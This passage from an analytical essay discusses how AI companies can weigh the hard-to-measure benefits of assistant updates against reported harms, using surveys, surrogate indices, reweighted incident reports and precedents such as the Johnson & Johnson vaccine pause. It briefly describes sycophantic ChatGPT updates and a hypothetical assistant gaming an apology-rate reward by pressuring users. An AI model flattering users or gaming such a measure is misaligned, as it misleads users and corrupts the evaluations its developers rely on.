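The larger problem is that a transcript doesn't show what the user did next. It is also poor evidence of how the user felt. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

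Surveys can reveal some of these unreported benefits. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users. A developer could similarly survey a random sample of users who had a quarrel and ask what happened next. Without a holdout group, the developer still wouldn't know what those users would have done anyway.

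### Asking the other person

Even an honest user can report only their own side of a quarrel. They may say they apologised when the other person heard an excuse. The other person is the best judge of whether the apology was fair, but researchers rarely ask them. Ibrahim and colleagues count unintended harm to outsiders as a category of harm, and give the example of a biased model that leads a user to make a discriminatory hiring decision. But the effects they propose to measure are changes in the user's mind and actions, and the quality of what the user and the model produce.

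One method is to ask users for permission to contact the other person. If 30% agree and 30% of the people contacted reply, the company will get a reply for 9% of the users it asks, so it needs to ask about 93,000 users in each group to get 8,400 replies. The replies will also come disproportionately from quarrels that ended well, since few people want a company to write to someone they are no longer speaking to. In an abusive relationship, the message could put the user in danger by revealing that they had asked for help.

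Recruiting pairs beforehand avoids some of this. Researchers could enrol siblings, couples or flatmates who both agree to take part, randomly assign one of them a version of the assistant, and ask the other every few weeks whether that person has treated them fairly. The second person wouldn't know which version the first had, so their opinion of AI couldn't easily bias their answers. But pairs who volunteer probably get on better than most, and the researchers would learn little about families that have stopped talking.

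Some conduct is already public. Foote and colleagues could check how their participants treated others because anyone can read Reddit comments, but nobody keeps a similar record of what people say at home.

### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

Some benefits take longer to appear than any company will wait. An apology, for example, matters mostly because of what follows, such as two sisters being on good terms a year later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate such effects early. The method combines data from an experiment, showing who received the treatment and some early results, with a second dataset that includes both early results and later outcomes. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how to predict the later outcome from the early results, then apply that prediction to the experiment.

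In the simplest case this only takes multiplication. Suppose past surveys show that people who apologised within two weeks were 20 percentage points more likely to be on good terms a year later, and that people who had spoken again within a month were 10 points more likely, when both are considered together. If the update raises apologies by two points and renewed contact by three, its predicted effect on being on good terms is

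2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.7 percentage points

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. With only six quarters of results, the prediction came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years.

The method depends on three assumptions. The comparison in the experiment has to be fair, which random assignment ensures. The treatment must affect the later outcome only through the early results, and those results must predict the later outcome in the same way in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often dispute the second assumption, and it can't be tested with these two sets of data alone. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise children's later earnings through skills that test scores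 don't capture. A candid assistant could likewise teach someone to notice their own faults, which could have a large effect on how often they quarrel next year without changing how often they apologize this month.

Other failures make an effect look larger than it is. People who apologise readily may be kinder people who would have stayed on good terms anyway. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes of this kind can even reverse the answer, so that an early measure improves while the later outcome gets worse. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how an index can also exaggerate an effect when people who did well early went on to receive more help, because the results of that help are counted as results of their early success. In the invented example, some of the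 sisters who apologised may also have gone to family counselling. An apology that an assistant suggested may also repair less than one that somebody thought of alone.

The index can also underestimate benefits. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared its estimates with the real results of nine long trials in development economics. They found that its estimates of positive effects were too low by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, which they attribute partly to early measures that nobody had collected.

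Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix and found that predictions from 14 days of data led to the same conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The early predictions identified only 65% of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days. Relying on them would never have meant adopting a change that turned out to be clearly harmful, so their mistakes were mostly missed benefits. Netflix was also using a measure to predict a later average of the same measure, which is much easier than using one thing to predict another, such as using an apology to predict a friendship.

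Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that early and late effects are seldom in opposite directions. They listed changes to the quality of content as one exception, and these may be the closest parallel to making an assistant less flattering. YouTube once ranked "trashy" videos lower. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than the holdout group. Facebook turned off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month and less active after two years. Both companies measured use, not moral benefit, but their results show that people can take months to react to quality. The participants also agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments.

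### Reports of things that went well

Hospitals have long asked staff to report errors, and some now ask them to report good work too. The best-known scheme, Learning from Excellence, began in Birmingham in 2014. Staff fill in a short form about something a colleague did well, the colleague receives the report, and a team picks some reports to discuss in more depth.

The most encouraging result comes from the children's intensive care unit where the scheme started. Jones, Isaac and colleagues used it to discourage unnecessary antibiotics (*Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship*, 2019). Over six months they sent 554 reports praising good practice and held 76 interviews about it. The share of prescriptions that met their highest standard rose from 46% to 73%, and the unit used 6.5% fewer doses per bed-day than in the same months of the previous year. The rate of hospital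 infections didn't change measurably. This was a before-and-after comparison in one unit, so something else may have caused part of the improvement.

Members of the project team entered the reports themselves, and the team checked between four and eight beds a day to measure progress. If the scheme worked, it was because somebody went looking for good practice instead of waiting for people to send in praise.

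A controlled study was less encouraging. Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, followed nurses in a Norwegian recovery unit that adopted the scheme and in an intensive care unit that didn't. After 16 months they found no significant effect on engagement, teamwork, working conditions or attitudes to safety. The recovery unit had only about 80 staff, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Evidence on similar schemes is thin. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, a systematic review, found 16 tools for learning from success in healthcare, but most of the studies it reviewed only described them.

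An AI company could add a form that asks users what went well, who else was affected and what they would otherwise have done. It might discover kinds of benefit that its staff had never considered, just as complaints reveal unexpected harms. But it couldn't weigh benefits against harms by counting the forms. In the invented example, if the form made benefits a hundred times as likely to be reported, the company would receive 200 reports of apologies and 10 of serious distress. If one case of distress counts as much as 100 apologies, the reported harms would still outweigh the reported benefits by five to one. The two would be equal only if the company heard about one apology in every 200.

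### Benchmarks and reporting schemes

Benchmarks don't depend on users. ImpactBench, a public set of tests led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities, is unusual in giving benefits as much attention as harms. It has 460 measures of good behaviour, such as recommending professional help, and 349 of bad behaviour, such as making value judgements on the user's behalf. For each measure, an AI model plays a teenager or an adult in six invented situations, and another model judges each conversation. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten assistants tested showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided the bad behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for that.

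These percentages don't show whether assistants do more good than harm, since the tests for bad behaviour may be harder. The conversations are deliberately difficult, and the ImpactBench team says its scores aren't direct measures of effects on users. The majority view of an outside panel matched the AI judge in 83.3% of cases, but on some measures the panel's members agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, compares this kind of testing to the old joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. A benchmark is still a quick way to check whether an update changed the assistant's behaviour as intended.

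Longer tests come closer to real use. *It Is the Journey* recommends scoring whole dialogues instead of only the last message, because an assistant may drift over many turns. Its examples range from five-turn tests to a 40-turn test by OpenAI. But real crises can develop over hundreds of exchanges, and a test with a simulated user can't show whether a conversation led someone to apologise to their sister.

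Other proposals rely on evidence from real users. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent channel through which people report problems with one particular AI system. Unlike an incident database, it would be used to find patterns across many small experiences and link them to action, such as withdrawing an update. People shared examples of ChatGPT's flattery for amusement in April 2025, and Dai and colleagues want a way to catch failures that nobody would share for that reason.

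The channel could be open to users' families too, so the sister could in principle use it. But reporting would be voluntary, so the number of reports wouldn't show how common a problem was, and the proposal covers only bad experiences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a reporting system for adverse events. Its first principle is that policy should balance benefits against risks, but such a system would add evidence only about harms.

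The article in *JMIR Mental Health* quoted above, *It Is the Journey*, goes further and proposes linking conversations to health records. Clinicians would report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With the patient's consent, researchers would link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. They could then use recorded outcomes instead of guessing at a person's state. To learn about benefits, researchers would also need transcripts from people who stayed well, and health records would still omit benefits such as a reconciliation.

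### What trials and incident reports each miss

Trials measure a few thousand people closely, while incident reports can come from every user. In the invented example, trials therefore miss rare harms, and incident reports miss benefits that no one thinks to report.

| | Trial: 8,400 people given the update | Reports: all 10 million users with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Extra apologies that occur | 168 | 200,000 |
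| Extra apologies the company detects | A rise from 30% to 32% | About 2 reports |
| Cases of serious distress that occur | 0.17 on average | 200 |
| Cases of serious distress the company detects | Usually none | About 10 reports |

Finding no serious distress in the trial would be only mildly reassuring, because zero cases among 8,400 people rules out only rates above about 1 in 2,800. If the update seriously distresses a share p of the people who use it, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

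At that rate, the update would distress nearly 3,600 of the 10 million users each month instead of 200. If one case counts as much as 100 apologies, the harm would be greater than the benefit. So even if the trial proved the benefit and found no harm, the company could still not know whether the update does more good than harm. Harm and benefit would balance at 2,000 cases a month, or 1 in 5,000 users. To rule out a higher rate, the company would need to test the update on about 15,000 people and find no cases among them.

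Even this assumes that nobody becomes seriously distressed for other reasons. If one person in 1,000 becomes seriously distressed each month anyway, the trial has to detect a rise from 100 to 102 cases per 100,000 people. By the power formula, that takes about 40 million people per group, which is four times the number who bring a conflict in a month, so no trial of the update could find this harm by counting cases. Someone who reads the conversation behind a report may be able to see that the assistant contributed, although they can also be wrong.

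Besides incident reports, the company therefore needs an estimate of how many serious harms go unreported, which hospitals could help to provide. If clinicians in several cities identified 40 serious cases through the surveillance scheme described above, and the company had already heard of two of them, that would suggest it hears of about 5% of serious cases. With only two matches, the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

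### When a benefit measure becomes a training target

A company that can measure a benefit will be tempted to train its assistant to produce more of it. *It Is the Journey* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. If developers train a model on a fixed set of test questions, its score on those questions no longer shows how it behaves elsewhere. ImpactBench publishes its scenarios and transcripts, so anyone can check its results, but developers can also train on the published material.

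The same can happen with outcomes in the real world. Suppose the company rewards its assistant whenever users later say they apologised, and the share who do so rises from 32% to 40%. That raises the number of extra apologies a month, compared with the original version, from 200,000 to a million. But the easiest way to get more apologies is to press everyone for one, including people who did nothing wrong. If 600,000 of the million are unwarranted, and an unwarranted apology does as much harm as a warranted one does good, the harm exceeds the good by the equivalent of 200,000 apologies, yet the survey would show a benefit five times as large as before. Asking the recipients might not expose the problem, because people often enjoy apologies they aren't owed.

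Early measures are especially easy to exploit. A participant in the workshop on long-term experiments gave the example of a company that finds people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven goes up but no longer predicts activity on day 60. Similarly, if an assistant drafts apologies that users can send with one tap, apologising could stop predicting whether people make up.

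Companies can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of training, changing the test scenarios regularly, and having people who know both sides of a quarrel judge whether an apology was due. Keeping a measure out of training isn't enough if the company still uses it to choose what to release. If staff build 20 versions of an assistant and pick the one whose users apologise most, they are selecting for pressure on users to apologise as well as for good advice. They would then need to test that version on new users, with questions that played no part in choosing it.

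## Deciding whether to keep a change when the evidence is lopsided

A company with ten reports of serious distress and two of apologies can correct those numbers for under-reporting. But the corrected numbers are only as accurate as its estimates of how likely each harm or benefit is to be detected, and the estimate for benefits is usually a guess.

### Dividing reports by their detection probability

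Statisticians call this correction the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, trace it to a 1952 paper on survey sampling. If people in some group have a one in twenty chance of entering a sample, each one who does enter it stands for twenty. For reports, this means

estimated total = number of reports ÷ detection probability

In the invented example, 10 ÷ 0.05 gives 200 cases of serious distress, and 2 ÷ 0.00001 gives 200,000 extra apologies. If one case of distress counts as much as 100 apologies, the update's net value is +180,000, compared with −998 in the uncorrected tally.

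Biologists use the same method to count moose from the air, because trees hide some of the animals. Fieberg (2012), in *Estimating Population Abundance Using Sightability Models*, describes how they estimate the detection probability, which is the chance of seeing a moose in a given amount of cover. They fly over moose wearing radio collars and record whether the crew sees each one. If the crew misses one, they locate it by its signal and note how much cover it had. The Minnesota estimate used 124 such trials. If the probability is one half for some amount of cover, each moose the crew sees in that much cover counts as two.

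The method works because the collars reveal the animals that the crew missed. A company could try something similar by surveying users to find those who had apologised, then checking how many had told the company. But at a reporting rate of 1 in 100,000, it would need to find a million apologies to expect ten reports, and if it could find that many, it wouldn't need the reports. Wildlife researchers have a milder version of this problem. White (2005), in *Correcting wildlife counts using detection probabilities*, notes that they often see too few animals to estimate the detection probability.

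### How the correction fails

Two reports are too few for a precise estimate. Each report adds 100,000 extra apologies to the estimate, and a month with no reports would give an estimate of zero. Because of chance, two reports are compatible with anything from about 24,000 to 722,000 extra apologies (a 95% interval). If reports kept arriving at the same rate for a year, the range would narrow to between 128,000 and 298,000 a month.

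Waiting doesn't help if the detection probability is wrong. If benefits are ten times as likely to be reported as the company assumed, two reports imply 20,000 apologies, and the 200 cases of distress exactly cancel their benefit. If benefits are a tenth as likely to be reported, the same two reports imply 2 million apologies. Reweighting counters the push towards caution, but it also lets a company defend any popular update by assuming that hardly anyone reports its benefits.

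Datta and Polson retell a fable by the statistician Basu about how badly the method can go wrong. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, who is about average, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99% chance and the other 49 elephants share the remaining 1%. The draw picks Sambo, and the formula estimates the herd's total weight as slightly more than Sambo's own. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the formula would have multiplied his weight by 4,900. The estimates would average out correctly over many draws, but each one is absurd. The owner gets only one draw, much like a company deciding about an update after a month.

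Some benefits have no chance of being reported at all. No weight can recover these, because there are no reports to multiply.

### Benefits from a trial, harms from reports

The company can instead measure benefits in a trial and ignore reports of them. If a trial with 8,400 people per group finds that the share who apologize rises from 30% to 32%, the margin of error on that rise is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Across 10 million users, that means between 60,000 and 340,000 extra apologies. The company still has to rely on reports for evidence of harms, which are too rare for the trial to detect.

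American health officials combined evidence in a similar way in April 2021, when they paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six reports of rare blood clots in the brain. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors confirmed 15 clotting cases, three of them fatal, after about 8 million doses. Nobody could report a Covid infection that the vaccine had prevented, so the officials estimated the benefits with a model. They expected renewed use to prevent 3,926 to 9,395 hospital admissions and 586 to 1,435 deaths over six months, and to cause about 26 clotting cases. The officials lifted the pause after ten days and added a new warning.

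The officials based the 26 on reported cases. Even if half of all cases had gone unreported, the true figure would have been about 52, still far below the number of admissions prevented. The balance was closer for women aged 18 to 49, for whom a million doses would prevent six Covid deaths and cause about seven clotting cases.

The officials also gave ranges instead of single figures, as the table does for the invented update. The lowest net value combines the fewest apologies with the most distress, and the highest combines the most apologies with the least distress.

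| Evidence | Extra apologies | Serious distress | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only, both detection probabilities known | 24,000 to 722,000 | 96 to 368 | −13,000 to +712,000 |
| Trial for apologies, reports for distress | 60,000 to 340,000 | 96 to 368 | +23,000 to +330,000 |
| The same, but the chance of hearing about a case of distress could be anywhere from 2% to 10% | 60,000 to 340,000 | 48 to 920 | −32,000 to +335,000 |

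Only the middle row settles the question. In the last row, the company could try to find out how much distress goes unreported, or it could run a bigger trial. With four times as many people and the same result, there would be at least 130,000 extra apologies, enough to outweigh even 920 cases of distress.

Estimating harms and benefits as ranges reduces the push towards caution, because the company no longer treats unreported benefits as zero. Ranges also make it harder to claim a huge benefit without evidence. But a company that keeps an update only if its benefits outweigh its harms in the worst case will reject many good updates, since the harms are unlikely to be at the top of their range while the benefits are at the bottom of theirs.

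### Admitting that the evidence is insufficient

If the company has only reports, and its guess at the detection probability for benefits could be ten times too high or too low, the range runs from about 2,400 extra apologies to more than 7 million. The upper figure is more than the number of users who wouldn't have apologised without the change. Choosing a figure from the middle would be misleading.

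The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises doctors on screening and other preventive care, grades most services from A to D. When it can't tell whether a service's benefits exceed its harms, it makes no recommendation and issues an "I statement" instead. Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues (2009) report that some doctors called these statements "useless", since they still had to tell patients something. The panel considered adding a hint for or against each service but decided not to. It now gives doctors information about how much suffering the condition causes, what harm the service might do, how much money and time it takes, and what other doctors do. An archived list, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, sets out the research needed to fill the gaps.

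Petitti and colleagues explain that declining to recommend a preventive service is acceptable because the patient is healthy and can go without it. An AI company can't abstain, because users will get either the old version or the new one. Keeping the old version whenever there is doubt favours caution, but if the company always keeps whatever it has already released, an update that was released because people enjoyed it may stay for years. The company should at least say that it is relying on a default rather than evidence.

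### What another study is worth

A further study is worth paying for if it is likely enough to prevent a serious mistake. Suppose the company thinks the update is equally likely to produce 200,000 extra apologies a month or only 2,000, with 200 cases of distress either way. If one case of distress offsets 100 apologies, the net value is +180,000 at the higher figure and −18,000 at the lower one.

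| Without a study, the company would | Average monthly loss from being wrong | Loss over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the update | 9,000 apologies | 108,000 apologies |
| Reverse the update | 90,000 apologies | 1,080,000 apologies |

For a company that would otherwise keep the update, the $168,000 study described earlier is worthwhile if an apology is worth more than about $1.60. For one that would otherwise reverse it, the threshold is 16 cents. The company that would reverse the update therefore has more to gain from the study, though it may be less inclined to study an update it has already shelved.

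These figures are slightly too favourable, because a study of this size takes weeks and would miss a two-point effect one time in five. A study is also useless if no result would change the decision. Research can correct either bias, but a nervous company can always ask for one more study, and a company with a popular update can keep the update in place while the research continues. Setting an end date for the research limits how long either company can put off the decision.

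### Grounds fixed before release

Before anyone sees the results, the company can also write down what would make it keep or reverse an update. For the invented update, it might decide to reverse if serious distress appears to exceed the break-even point of 2,000 cases a month. With a 5% detection probability, 2,000 cases would produce 100 reports. The ten reports that arrive are far below that threshold, but a manager who read all ten without such a rule might find it very hard to keep the update.

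A fixed threshold for reversing a change reduces caution. It also reduces the tendency to please people if the company writes down that lower ratings alone aren't a reason to reverse. OpenAI's promise to let concerns about behaviour block a launch despite good ratings is a partial example. But if the company picks ratings as its criterion because they are easy to collect, it will have committed itself to pleasing people. A fixed threshold can also be dangerous when an update causes a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, so the company needs to be able to pause the update at any time.

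Releasing an update to a small group first is not enough if the company only invites comments. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* describes how OpenAI gave a few Pro subscribers a version of ChatGPT that merged its chat and work modes, and asked for feedback. Some complained that the assistant had lost its personality. Asking everyone in the group the same questions, chosen beforehand, would also show how many were better off.

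### The same standard for a reversal

A company that requires a trial before launching updates but reverses one after ten complaints will end up with too few good updates. American law has a rule against a similar imbalance in government. In 1977, the road safety regulator required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It later withdrew the requirement because carmakers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the industry's argument that withdrawing a rule deserves less scrutiny than making one. The Court accepted that serious uncertainty can justify withdrawing a rule, but said the regulator should generally explain why it acted without first looking for more evidence.

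The rule requires good reasons but doesn't set an amount of evidence, and judges can disagree about which reasons are good enough. Four of the nine judges thought the regulator had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. The rule also applies only to government agencies, and no AI developer appears to have published an equivalent for changes to its assistants' values.

The evidence can be lopsided from the day a change is released. In October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter answers and flatter people less. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI reported more factual errors than in the version released three weeks earlier, and lower scores on its health tests, including a drop from 51.7 to 48.7 on mental health. Infobae cites the specialist site Mixed,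 which pointed out that OpenAI's note gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. If OpenAI reconsiders the update, only the people who want to reverse it will have published figures to cite.

Requiring equally strong evidence of harms and benefits reduces caution but can make an AI more eager to please. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, long before anyone could have run a trial. A sensible compromise is to require little evidence to pause a change and much more to reverse it permanently. The vaccine officials did roughly this when they stopped vaccinations after six reports but waited for a full analysis before deciding what to do next.

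If both standards are low, a company will follow its users' moods. The March 2026 update that made ChatGPT less preachy also toned down its habit of telling people to "take a breath". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026) reports that users felt "infantilized" and that some cancelled their subscriptions. Those complaints are good evidence that the phrase annoyed people, but we can't learn from them whether it calmed anyone else.

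### Repairing part of a change

All nine justices in the State Farm case agreed that the regulator should have considered requiring airbags before it dropped the whole rule. The vaccine officials did choose a narrower remedy, a warning aimed mainly at younger women.

Repairing an update can be better than keeping or reversing it. Suppose that 150 of the 200 cases of serious distress occur among the 1% of users who mention severe depression. If the assistant goes back to treating those users as it did before the update, the company gives up about 2,000 apologies and prevents 150 cases of distress. The update's net value rises from 180,000 to 193,000, while a full reversal would reduce it to zero.

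AI models are harder to repair than this suggests, because training can alter many behaviours at once. Sam Altman said that the flattering version of GPT-4o had "some very good parts", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), but OpenAI still withdrew the whole version while testing fixes. When a fault may be endangering people, it is right to withdraw the change first and repair it afterwards.

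Repairs make the assistant less cautious, but a long series of them can also push it towards pleasing users. Each repair removes something that users complained about, so after a dozen the candid assistant may be as flattering as the one it replaced, even though nobody decided to reverse the update. The company therefore needs to measure the benefit again after each substantial repair.

### Judges from outside the company

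A company that profits from an update shouldn't be the only judge of its benefits. In the vaccine case, an outside committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults. One member abstained because she had taken part in studies involving companies that made Covid vaccines. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women, so their dissent was also useful to people deciding whether to get vaccinated.

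Outsiders already test AI models to some extent. The news site Felesteen reports in *إنهاء سلوك "المجاملة المفرطة".. خطوة لإعادة ضبط "تشات جي بي تي* that studies involving the City University of New York, King's College London and the research lab Transluce found OpenAI's newer models less likely to encourage delusional thinking. The account is brief and second-hand, and the finding covers only how the models behave. To judge whether users are better off, outsiders would need results from a holdout group, which only the company can provide.

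Outside judges are less likely to favor an update because it pleases users, since they have no stake in how many users return the next day. But they may be more cautious than the company because, like drug regulators, they would hear mostly about the harmful updates they approved. One remedy is to have them publish, whenever they reject an update, both the harm they expect to prevent and the benefits they expect users to lose.
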